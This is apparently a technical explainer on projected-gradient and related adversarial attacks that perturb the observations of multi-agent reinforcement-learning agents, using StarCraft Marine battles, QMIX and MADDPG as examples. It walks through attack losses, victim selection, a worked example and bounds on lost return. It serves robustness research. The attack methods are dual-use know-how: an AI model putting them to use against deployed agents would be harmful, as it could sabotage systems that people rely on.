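# Projected-gradient attacks on the observations of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

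## Agents, observations and what the attacker can change

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and reward to act in a shared environment. Each agent today is a neural network that takes in a vector of numbers describing its surroundings, called its observation, and outputs a choice of action. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute a small change to its input that causes a large change in its output. An observation attack exploits this while the agent is running, replacing its true observation with a slightly altered one so that it doesn't take the action it otherwise would have. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up the alteration in many small steps, is a standard way to compute it.

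An attack that changes an agent's action may not make its team lose, because the new action may be nearly as good or teammates may make up for it. This causes much of the difficulty in this field.

### Five Marines against six

The usual test bed is SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced it as a common benchmark in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), and *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it as widely used. In one battle, five Marines, each controlled by a separate agent, face six controlled by the game's built-in AI, a hand-written script that sends them to attack at the start. The episode ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

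At every time step, each agent receives the distance, relative horizontal and vertical position, health, shield and unit type of each unit within its sight range, a circle of radius 9. It also receives the last actions of the teammates it can see and the terrain at eight points around it. The environment divides every feature by its maximum, so an enemy 4.5 away has a distance of 0.5. The agent sees nothing beyond the circle and cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. This is called partial observability, because the true state of the world contains more than any one agent observes. Some papers loosely call the observation the agent's "state" too. The agent then moves, stops, or attacks a particular enemy within its shooting range of 6.

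An agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same input, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. Because a Marine learns little from a single observation, its network often has a memory of earlier observations and actions. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such agents, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) suggest that an attacker might exploit this memory so that one false observation keeps affecting later steps.

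*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) trained agents with a reward for the damage the team dealt, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing every enemy, rescaled so that the maximum total was 20. SMAC's default reward follows the same pattern. A losing team still collects points for damage, so a higher reward doesn't always mean a higher win rate.

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

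$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Suppose a Marine's network assigns a Q-value of 12.1 to attacking the nearest enemy and 11.9 to stepping back. The Marine will attack the enemy, but an attacker has only a small gap to close to make it step back instead. If the estimates are right, that change would reduce the team's return only slightly. If the Q-value of stepping back were 6, the change would be harder to cause and much more damaging.

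### Learning together, acting alone

Agents that learn separately have trouble because their teammates are also learning and keep changing their behaviour. The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which usually happens in a simulator, the learning algorithm has access to all observations, all actions and the full state of the map. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. QMIX and MADDPG are the two standard examples, and they differ in which network chooses the action.

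In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates a Q-value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. While training is under way, a further network (the mixing network) combines the agents' individual values into one estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$. The weights of the mixing network depend on the full state of the map, but Rashid and colleagues force them to be non-negative, which guarantees that

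$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's, so the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, and the Marines can play without the mixing network. However, QMIX cannot represent the values exactly if one agent's best move depends on what another does at the same moment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns of this limitation.

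*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, in which every agent has an actor network that picks its action and a critic network that estimates how good an action is. The actor receives only its own agent's observation and outputs a continuous action, such as a push of a certain strength. The critic receives all agents' observations and actions, and its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the actor. Critics are not used during execution. Because each agent has its own critic, agents can have different or even directly opposed rewards, so the method also works for adversaries.

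*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, but its centralised critic still is. Attacks on MADDPG agents are therefore of interest today mainly because newer methods such as MAPPO also train their actors with a centralised critic.

An attacker has to target the network that runs during the game, which is the agent's own Q-network in QMIX and the actor in MADDPG. A critic or mixing network, if the attacker has it, can only help identify which wrong actions would do harm.

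### Cooperative, competitive and mixed rewards

Researchers classify multi-agent problems by how the agents are rewarded. In a cooperative problem, all agents share the reward. In a competitive problem, the agents are rivals. The clearest case is the zero-sum game, which *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines as a game where one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed problems combine cooperation and competition. Standen and colleagues give the example of two competing teams, each with a common reward.

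The battle of the Marines is a cooperative problem with a single team reward. The six enemies follow a script and have no reward and learn nothing, so for the five Marines they are part of the environment, like the terrain. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly because it is easier to evaluate, with no need to settle which opponents the agents should face. This choice also limits what an attack on SMAC can show. The scripted enemies exploit the mistakes an attack causes only as far as their fixed rules happen to allow, whereas a learning opponent might find better ways to exploit them.

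### What the attacker may and may not do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do. In observation attacks, the attacker acts after training, when the victim's weights are fixed. During the game, it replaces the victim's clean observation $o$ with an altered one, $\tilde{o}$, in which each feature differs from its true value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker usually has white-box access, meaning it knows the victim's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. An untargeted attack tries to make the victim choose any action other than the one it would choose given $o$, while a targeted attack tries to make it choose a specific action.

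Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as making the team's return as small as possible under constraints that, adapted slightly for observations, come to this:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{o}), \qquad s' \sim P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The action $a$ depends on the altered observation. The next state $s'$ depends on that action and on the true state $s$, which the attacker has not changed. So a false observation does harm only through the actions it leads to.

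If an enemy is at distance 6.2, just out of a Marine's range, an attacker with a budget of 0.05, the value Guo and colleagues used on SMAC, can shift the distance feature by the equivalent of 0.45 and make the enemy appear at 5.75. The Marine's network then receives a target within range, but the game still does not permit the shot because the enemy has not moved. Real attacks usually change all the features at once, in the directions the gradient gives, and the resulting observation may not match any battle that could occur.

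In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) let the attacker alter only one agent's observations. They argue that an intruder in a distributed system might well get into one node and not the rest, which seems reasonable. White-box access is a stronger assumption, because the intruder must also have access to the victim's network. If the weights are hidden, an attacker can train a surrogate network to imitate the victim and hope that perturbations that fool the surrogate also fool the victim.

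The budget, ε, is the oddest part of the model. With images, a small ε means that a person looking at the picture won't notice the change. People don't look at a Marine's feature vector, so an intruder who can write to it has no obvious reason to stop at 0.05. In these experiments, ε is probably best read as a measure of how sensitive the policy is, and only secondarily as a limit on a real attacker.

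Standen and colleagues count observation attacks as one of five ways to attack an agent during execution. Some other attacks are easy to confuse with them. Poisoning corrupts training, for instance by flipping the sign of some rewards, so that the agent learns a bad policy. An action attack replaces the agent's action after the agent has chosen it, and leaves the observation unchanged. An attacker who controls an opponent changes the environment through legal moves, and the victim observes the result accurately.

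### From image classifiers to agents

The technique came from computer vision, where Szegedy and colleagues had found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier give the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this happens because deep networks behave almost linearly, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as many people had suspected. If an attacker moves each input of a weighted sum by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With thousands of inputs, the total change is large even though each individual change is tiny. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every feature by the full ε in the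 direction of its gradient's sign. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, FGSM raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Taking one large step is a crude way to increase the loss when the loss surface is curved. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement, introduced by Kurakin and colleagues, that takes several smaller steps and clips the result so that it stays within ε.

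In February 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues released *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, which they present as the first work to feed adversarial examples to a trained agent at run time. They had to solve two small problems to use FGSM. First, a classifier's loss compares its output with a correct label, and a game has no labels, so they assumed that the trained agent chose well and treated its preferred action as the correct one. Second, a deep Q-network (DQN) agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and most very small changes to the input do not change that action, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore used a softmax to convert the Q-values into smooth probabilities, but only when computing the attack.

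They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases a budget of 0.001, on pixel values from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more, and DQN agents tended to suffer most. Perturbations computed on a different policy trained for the same game also lowered the score, but by less. In May of the same year, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) compared adversarial examples with random noise, an important baseline for judging such results, and found the adversarial examples an order of magnitude more effective.

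PGD in its present form dates from June 2017, when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues combined the small steps and the return to the allowed range with random starting points in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For some images they restarted the search 100,000 times. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar values of the loss, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. But the evidence for the conjecture came from two sets of small images, and it may not carry over to agents with memories and short feature vectors.

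Lin and colleagues, who in 2020 believed they were the first to attack a cooperative team, describe three ways this differs from attacking agents that take images as input. First, a wrong action does not necessarily reduce the reward. Second, the mixing network is a poor guide to which actions do reduce it, because it learned its values on the assumption that every agent acts well. Third, the input has only 96 features in their case, compared with 28,224 pixel values in the four stacked frames that Atari agents receive.

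Goodfellow's weighted sum gives an idea of how much the observation's length $n$ matters. If every feature moves by plus or minus ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the attack's effect is at most the square root of $n$ times the typical effect of the noise. That is about 168 times for the Atari frames and a little under 10 for the Marine. Policies are not weighted sums, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that random noise should come much closer to matching the gradient attack on a team like this than on an agent that plays from the screen.

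## How the perturbation is computed

PGD runs anew at every time step, just before the victim acts. It uses back-propagation, which during training computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. During an attack, the weights stay fixed, and the attacker continues the calculation back to the input to find how the loss would change if each feature of the observation changed slightly.

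### One time step

For a single victim, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on $o$ and record the clean action $a^*$.
2. Choose a starting point $\tilde{o}^0$, either $o$ itself or a random point within ε of it.
3. Compute a loss $L$ that rises as the network's output moves away from the clean action.
4. Back-propagate to get the gradient of $L$ with respect to each feature of the observation.
5. Move each feature by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
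6. Clip each feature to within ε of its true value and to the range the environment allows.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a fixed number of times, keeping the best observation found so far.
8. Pass that observation to the victim, which acts on it.

In symbols, steps 3 to 6 are

$$\tilde{o}^{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}\left(\tilde{o}^{k} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_{\tilde{o}} L(\tilde{o}^{k})\right).$$

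The clipping is the "projection" in the method's name. FGSM is the special case that takes one step, starting at $o$, with α equal to ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the loss with one that rises as the output moves towards the chosen action.

Taking only the sign of the gradient makes sense because ε limits each feature separately, so changing one feature by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, limit the perturbation's overall length instead. A larger change to one feature then leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker has to move along the gradient itself, making the largest changes to the features that matter most.

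Clipping to valid values matters for short feature vectors. For example, a Marine at full health has a health feature of 1. With ε at 0.05, the attacker can lower this feature to 0.95 but cannot raise it, which halves the range of possible changes to it.

The number of steps times α must be at least ε, or the search can't reach the edge of the allowed range. If the search starts at a random point on the opposite side, it may have to cover up to twice that distance. *PGN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 50 PGD steps on Atari games. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) mostly used 10, and found that using 50 didn't further reduce the reward of its most robust Atari agents.

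### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, has a case where small steps succeed and one large step fails. A Marine chooses between firing and retreating. The attacker can change two features of its observation, the Marine's own health (by $u$) and the health of the nearest enemy (by $v$). The margin, here the Q-value of firing minus that of retreating, is

$$M(u,v) = 0.11 + 0.5u - v + 4\max(0,\, -u - 0.05).$$

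With no perturbation, the margin is 0.11 and the Marine fires. The attacker has to bring the margin below zero. Raising the enemy's apparent health lowers the margin, and so does slightly lowering the Marine's. But once the Marine's apparent health has dropped by more than 0.05, the last term becomes nonzero and further reductions quickly raise the margin again. Neural networks contain many such terms because their most common building block, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero up to a threshold and increases linearly beyond it.

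Let ε be 0.10 and α be 0.04. At the clean observation, the margin's gradient is 0.5 in $u$ and −1 in $v$, so the attacker should lower $u$ and raise $v$. FGSM changes each by the full 0.10 and crosses the threshold partway through the step.

| Point | $u$ | $v$ | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | fire |
| FGSM | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | fire |
| PGD, step 1 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | fire |
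| PGD, step 2 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | fire |
| PGD, step 3 | −0.04 | 0.10 | −0.01 | retreat |
| PGD, step 4 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | fire |

FGSM increases the Marine's preference for firing. PGD also overshoots the threshold, at its second step, but then computes a new gradient. At $u = -0.08$ the gradient for $u$ is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so the third step raises $u$ back to −0.04. The same step raises $v$ to 0.12, which is clipped to 0.10. The margin is now 0.11 − 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.01, so the Marine retreats.

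A fourth step undoes this, and the search then alternates between −0.01 and 0.09 for the rest of the run. This doesn't affect an attacker who keeps the best observation, but one who uses the last observation fails whenever the number of steps is even. Some published attacks use the last observation, including *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025), a 20-step attack on cooperative teams with continuous actions. Its target agents output the strength of a push, so there is no threshold to cross, but an earlier observation may still have been more harmful than the last.

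A smaller α would also help. With steps of 0.01, the action doesn't flip until the ninth step, but the eleventh brings the margin to −0.015, the lowest possible within the budget.

Random sign noise, a control in which every feature moves by plus or minus ε at random, never works here. It can only produce the four corners of the allowed square, where the margins are 0.06, 0.16, 0.26 and 0.36. Even noise spread evenly over the square would make the Marine retreat only about 0.6% of the time. These failures depend on the threshold. Without the last term, FGSM succeeds with a margin of −0.04, and random sign noise reaches the same corner one time in four.

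### Losses built on the clean action

If the policy has only two actions, the attacker can lower the margin between them, but with a dozen actions there are several ways to define "away from the clean action", and they don't all give the same direction.

The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, borrowed from image classifiers. Write $z_b$ for the network's output for action $b$, which is a Q-value in QMIX and an unnormalised score in most stochastic policies. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, $p_b = e^{z_b} / \sum_c e^{z_c}$. The loss and its gradient are

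$$L = -\log p_{a^*}(\tilde{o}), \qquad \nabla L = \sum_b p_b \nabla z_b - \nabla z_{a^*}.$$

The gradient is the probability-weighted mean of all the actions' gradients, minus the clean action's own. Because the probabilities sum to 1, it can also be written as

$$\nabla L = \sum_{b \neq a^*} p_b \left(\nabla z_b - \nabla z_{a^*}\right),$$

so the attack raises the other actions relative to the clean one, with most weight on the likeliest alternatives. In the example above there is only one alternative, and the signs are exactly those for lowering the margin.

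The margin loss, $\max_{b \neq a^*} z_b - z_{a^*}$, is similar but compares $a^*$ only with the highest-scoring other action. Zhang and colleagues use it to train robust Q-networks, using PGD to search for the worst observation at each training step.

A simpler option is to lower the clean action's output and ignore the rest. Guo and colleagues did this on SMAC in 2022, with one step of size ε:

$$\tilde{o} = o - \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_o z_{a^*}(o).$$

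The stated aim is to minimise the probability of the clean action. That would give the same gradient direction as cross-entropy, but the formula is applied to the output before any softmax, so it omits the weighted mean of the other actions' gradients. The attack can then fail because the other actions' outputs may fall along with the clean action's.

The Marine from the previous section has Q-values of 12.1 for attacking and 11.9 for stepping back. Suppose that lowering its health feature by 0.10 lowers both values by 0.3, because a weaker Marine can expect a worse battle whichever action it takes. The values become 11.8 and 11.6, and it still attacks. Now suppose that lowering a second feature by 0.10 lowers the value of attacking by 0.05 and the value of stepping back by 0.08. A perturbation chosen only to reduce the value of attacking will lower this feature too, which widens the margin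 by 0.03. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the health feature is zero, because a shift common to all actions cancels out, and the gradient for the second feature leads the perturbation to raise it, which narrows the margin.

How often this happens in trained agents has to be measured, but Q-networks seem especially prone to it. Much of a Q-value reflects how the battle is going overall, and the differences between actions can be small by comparison. An attack's failure under this loss is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust.

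### Maximal action difference, and why it needs a random start

Zhang and colleagues wanted an attack for continuous actions that didn't depend on a critic. Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack maximises the distance between the action distribution on the clean observation and the one on the perturbed observation. As the distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

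$$L_{\text{MAD}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{o})\big).$$

For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the divergence reduces to the squared distance between the two mean actions, with each direction scaled by the spread. A deterministic actor like MADDPG's has no spread, which makes the divergence unusable, so the attacker uses the unscaled squared distance $\|\pi(o) - \pi(\tilde{o})\|^2$ instead.

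For discrete actions with a softmax, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{MAD}} = \sum_b \big(p_b(\tilde{o}) - p_b(o)\big) \nabla z_b(\tilde{o}).$$

At the clean observation, $\tilde{o} = o$ and every bracket is zero. The same holds for squared distance. The loss is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and an attacker who starts at $o$ and follows the gradient's sign never moves. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because it compares the output with a fixed label, and the policy almost never assigns that label a probability of exactly 1.

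Starting from a random point within the budget gets the search off the flat spot, where the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the gradient steps, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which has the same effect. For the other losses, a random start is optional but useful if different starts lead to different places. Random starts complicate the comparison with noise, however. If the starting point already flips the action, the gradient steps were not needed to change it. An attack with ten restarts also gets ten random draws, so a control with only one draw is not an equal comparison.

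The side of the flat spot where the search starts also matters, because MAD counts any difference in the policy's output as success. If a policy gives firing a probability of 0.6 on the clean observation, raising it to 0.99 is a large difference but leaves the preferred action unchanged. In the worked example, the largest action difference within the budget is at the corner where both features fall by 0.10 and the margin rises to 0.36, so a perfect MAD attack would make the Marine more likely to fire. Cross-entropy or the margin loss therefore seems safer for discrete actions. With continuous actions, any change in the output changes what the agent does, though not always for the worse.

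### Lowering the critic's value

None of the losses so far contain any estimate of harm. If the attacker has a critic, it can look directly for the observation that leads to the worst action. With $s$ for the true state, the loss is

$$L = -Q\big(s, \pi(\tilde{o})\big).$$

The perturbation affects the value only through the actor's action. Back-propagation first computes how the value changes with the action, then how the action changes with the observation, and multiplies the two. This matches the attack's effect in the game, where the battle continues from the true state and only the action differs.

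Pattanaik and colleagues, who introduced the critic-based attack, computed the gradient differently. They fed the perturbed observation to the critic as well, which gives $-Q(\tilde{s}, \pi(\tilde{o}))$, where $\tilde{s}$ is the perturbed state. The gradient of the value then has two parts:

$$\nabla Q = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

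The first part is misleading because following it lowers the critic's estimate of the situation, which has no effect on the battle. Suppose that raising one feature by a unit adds 8 to the critic's value directly, but leads the actor to an action worth 0.5 less. The sum is 7.5, so the attacker lowers the feature, which improves the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues call this a "glitch" and report that the corrected form works better. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) adopts the same correction and gives another reason for it, that a critic may be unreliable on states that did not appear in its training.

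The original method has a safeguard against a poor direction. Pattanaik and colleagues try several random distances along the direction, use the critic to score each resulting action *at the true state*, and keep the worst. This selection is sound even if the direction is poor. They also tried drawing several random perturbations, without a gradient, and keeping the most harmful. On two small control tasks, that beat both a one-step gradient attack and a multi-step descent with no selection. For agents with short observations, choosing well among candidates may matter as much as having a gradient.

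Guo, Liu and Zhou also feed the perturbed state to the critic. They combine its value with the distance from the clean action $a^{(0)}$:

$$L = -0.01\, Q\big(\tilde{s}, \pi(\tilde{o})\big) + 0.99\, \big\|\pi(\tilde{o}) - a^{(0)}\big\|.$$

The attack includes a distance term because critics can be inaccurate. The search starts at the clean observation, where this term, as with MAD, gives no direction (the usual software returns a gradient of zero there). So only the critic can determine the first step, and because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, even a critic weight of 0.01 produces a full-size step. The distance term can contribute from the second step on. The misleading part of the critic's gradient therefore has the most influence on the first step, which sets the side of the clean observation from which the distance term pushes outwards.

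Zhang and colleagues describe drawbacks that remain even when the critic is used correctly. The critic's accuracy limits the attack's strength. An intruder may not find a critic, since the agents play without one. Many methods also don't learn the right kind of critic. PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO builds, learns the value of a state, $V(s)$, rather than the value of an action in that state. Minimising $V(\tilde{s})$ finds observations that look bad, because its gradient contains only the misleading part.

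Zhang and colleagues propose the Robust Sarsa attack. The attacker watches the fixed policy play and trains a new Q-network on the recorded actions and rewards. The training loss penalises both prediction error and sharp changes in the network's estimate when the action changes slightly. They argue that without the second penalty, the gradient can lead to an action that the network wrongly rates as bad.

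When actions are discrete, the critic's gradient can't pass through the choice of action because that choice is discontinuous. The attacker can instead average the Q-values, weighted by the softmax probabilities, or pick the action with the lowest Q-value on the clean observation and run a targeted attack towards it. Pattanaik and colleagues use the second method because making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. Li and colleagues choose their target in the same way. If the victim is a Q-network, the attacker can use its Q-values and doesn't need a separate critic.

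The worst action is the hardest one for a targeted attack to induce, because its score is furthest below that of the action the policy prefers. If the attack fails, the Marine may do what it would have done anyway.

### One victim or several

With several agents, the attacker must first choose whose observations to change. Lin and colleagues choose one fixed agent. Guo, Liu and Zhou draw a new random set of victims at every time step. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) also pick victims at random in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, so that a lucky or deliberate choice doesn't inflate the result.

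These choices correspond to different attackers. An attacker who can switch agents at each step must have access to all of them, even if only one receives false data at a time. Random selection also measures average vulnerability. A tester interested in the worst case would try every possible set, which takes little compute for the ten possible pairs of five Marines but much more for large teams.

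The perturbations can be computed separately or together. For cross-entropy, the margin loss and MAD, the choice makes no difference, because the team's loss is a sum with one term per victim, and each term depends only on that victim's observation. The gradient of the sum therefore contains the same values as the gradients computed one victim at a time.

A critic that takes in all the agents' actions changes this. Suppose two Marines hold a narrow passage. If either steps back, the other still blocks it, but if both do, the enemy gets through. An attacker who considers each Marine with the other's action held fixed sees little to gain from either retreat. Zhu and colleagues define this interaction as

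$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is the change in the critic's value when all the victims' actions change together, and $\Delta_i$ is the change when only victim $i$'s does. They prove that joint optimisation is no worse than separate optimisation when this quantity is zero or positive. In fact a perfect joint search can never do worse, since the separately chosen actions are among those it considers. A gradient search gives no such guarantee, because it may stop at a poor solution.

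QMIX is an exception because its estimated team value never falls when one agent's value rises. The joint action with the lowest estimated team value therefore consists of each victim's own lowest-valued action, and a joint search cannot find a lower one. This is a property of the estimate, though, and in the real battle the effect of one agent's action may well depend on what the others do, as in a narrow passage. The mixing network could still help in choosing which agents to attack.

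Zhu and colleagues' own attack works in two stages. Their agents must keep a safety cost below a limit while they earn reward, and the attack aims to raise that cost. The attacker first searches for the combination of victims' actions that the critic rates as most costly, while an inner loop lets the other agents adjust their actions slightly to lower the cost. The attacker then runs projected gradient steps on each victim's observation to bring the victim's output close to its chosen action. The second-stage loss is a squared distance, as in MAD, and the search starts at the clean observation. The search doesn't get stuck there because it minimises the distance to an action different from the victim's original one, so the distance isn't at a minimum at the start.

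Guo and colleagues' QMIX agents all run copies of one network, as is common, so an attacker who extracts the weights from one Marine has white-box access to the whole team. The attacker can also compute all the victims' gradients in a single batch. The perturbations still differ because each Marine observes something different.

### Memory, categories and forbidden actions

Most SMAC agents, and those of Guo, Liu and Zhou, have a recurrent network, which carries a memory $h$ from one time step to the next. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines each agent's policy as a function of its whole local history. The action at time $t$ depends on the perturbed observation and on $h_{t-1}$. The attacker must restore $h_{t-1}$ before every gradient step, or the search will advance the memory as if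 several time steps had passed.

A false observation also corrupts the victim's memory, which makes "the clean action" ambiguous at the next step. It could mean the action the victim would take given the true observation and its corrupted memory, or the action it would take if no attack had ever happened. The attacker can compute the second only by running another copy of the network on the true observations. The two definitions can give different counts of how many actions an attack flipped, and papers seldom specify which they use.

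The gradient also omits the perturbation's effect on later actions through the memory. To include this effect, the attacker would have to predict future observations and back-propagate through several time steps. Guo, Liu and Zhou acknowledge that any attack that works one step at a time has a related weakness, because the best attacker might accept a small effect now to lead the agents into a trap later.

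Some features are categorical. In SMAC, for example, a teammate's last action is encoded as a row of zeros with a single one. PGD can change the one to 0.95 and a zero to 0.05, a combination that never occurs in the game. Swapping one category for another would require a change of 1, far outside any usual budget. The attacker can leave such features unchanged by setting their gradients to zero, which is more realistic, or allow the change and treat the result as a test of the network's sensitivity.

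Lee and colleagues' attack has no such budget, so it can change a feature by much more than 0.05. It splits the team into two groups and zeroes the features of the first group's observations that carry the most information about the second group's actions. In one StarCraft example with eight agents, it zeroes 35 features of one agent's observation, most of which show where the other seven agents are. The result is still arguably more plausible than a typical PGD perturbation, because an agent also receives zeros when a teammate is out of sight.

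The attacker should remove unavailable actions before computing the softmax or the margin, because the agent chooses only among the actions available to it. Suppose a Marine's network outputs 12.1 for attacking enemy A, 12.0 for attacking enemy B and 11.9 for stepping back, but B is out of range. An attacker who ignores this restriction will concentrate on B as the closest rival to A. Even if the perturbation gives B the highest output, the Marine cannot attack B and may attack A as before. The attacker should also skip any agent with only one available action, such as a dead Marine.

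### Computing time

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much computation as FGSM, and each restart adds the same amount again. This can still be fast for small networks. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* reports that its critic-guided attacks converge within a few steps, in under 10 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues measured much longer times on a simulated robot-hand task. Simpler critic-guided attacks took about 0.4 seconds per time step with two victims and 0.7 with four, while their own two-stage attack took about 0.6 in both cases.

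Computation time doesn't matter in a simulator, because the game can be paused during the attack. A real attacker has to finish before the agent acts, and 0.6 seconds would be too slow for many robots. Li and colleagues avoid the search by training a second network that outputs a perturbation for any observation in a single pass. The slow computation then happens during training, which requires recordings of the victim at play. Unlike PGD, their method applies the size limit as a penalty in the training loss, so a perturbation can exceed the limit unless the attacker clips the output.

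## What theory says about the value lost

An agent takes the action it rates highest. If its ratings are accurate, any other action is at best equally good, so an attack that changes the action can't raise the return and will usually lower it. Every untargeted attack relies on this argument. The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can range from no loss of return to losing the game.

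### The cost of one wrong action

Let $a^*$ be the clean action and $b$ the action the victim takes on the perturbed observation. Switching from $a^*$ to $b$ reduces the value by $Q(o,a^*) - Q(o,b)$, which is the clean margin if $b$ is the second-best action. Both values are evaluated at the clean observation $o$ because the battle continues from the true state. The values at $\tilde{o}$ only determine which action the victim takes.

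Suppose that each Q-value changes by at most $L$ per unit of observation change, so a perturbation within ε moves it by at most $L\epsilon$. The victim takes $b$ because $Q(\tilde{o},b) \ge Q(\tilde{o},a^*)$. Then

$$Q(o,b) \;\ge\; Q(\tilde{o},b) - L\epsilon \;\ge\; Q(\tilde{o},a^*) - L\epsilon \;\ge\; Q(o,a^*) - 2L\epsilon.$$

The outer two steps use the bound on how much a value can change, and the middle step uses the victim's choice of action. The wrong action's estimated value is therefore at most $2L\epsilon$ below that of the best action. If the network is smooth and the budget is small, the attacker cannot make the victim take an action whose estimated value is far below the best.

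$L$ can be large. Because ε limits each feature separately, $L$ must be at least the sum of a Q-value's slopes over all the features. With 96 features and an average slope of 0.5, $L$ is 48, and an ε of 0.05 allows the value to drop by 4.8. For a Marine whose best action has a value of about 12, that is a loss of about 40%.

This limit may be much looser than necessary, though, because shifting every action's Q-value equally changes no decision. Lin and colleagues plotted the slopes for a QMIX agent and found that the slopes for any one feature were often similar across actions. A tighter bound uses the differences between Q-values. If the difference between any two actions' Q-values changes by at most $L_M$ per unit of observation change, choosing the wrong action loses at most $L_M\epsilon$ in value. In the example with 96 features, if the slopes of any two actions differ by 0.02 per feature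 on average, the limit drops from 4.8 to about 0.1.

In the worked example of the Marine that fires or retreats, switching from firing to retreating loses 0.11 in value, which is the margin at the clean observation. The margin of −0.01 that PGD reached is for the perturbed observation, which doesn't describe the actual battle. The margin's slopes in this example add up to at most 4.5, so the bound on the loss at a budget of 0.10 is 0.45. The true limit is 0.125, because the lowest margin within the budget is −0.015, which is 0.125 below the clean margin. If the Marine had preferred firing by more than 0.125, with everything else the same, no perturbation within the budget would have changed its action.

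All of this assumes accurate Q-values at the clean observation. If each estimate may be off by 0.1, the true margin behind an estimate of 0.11 could be anything from −0.09 to 0.31, so the attack may have improved the Marine's play. Errors of that size could not make an estimated margin of 6 negative.

### From one step to a whole game

The performance-difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, adds up the costs of single steps. Zhu and colleagues derive a version of it for an attack that stops after $K$ steps. Let $V(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under clean play. At each step of an attacked game, take the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and subtract the value of the current one:

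$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Discounting these terms and adding them up cancels every intermediate $V$. What remains is the return collected under attack minus the clean return from the starting state. On average, each term is also the Q-value of the action taken minus that of the clean action. So, for an agent that always takes its clean action when left alone,

$$\text{clean return} - \text{attacked return} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t,a^*_t) - Q(s_t,b_t)\big)\Big].$$

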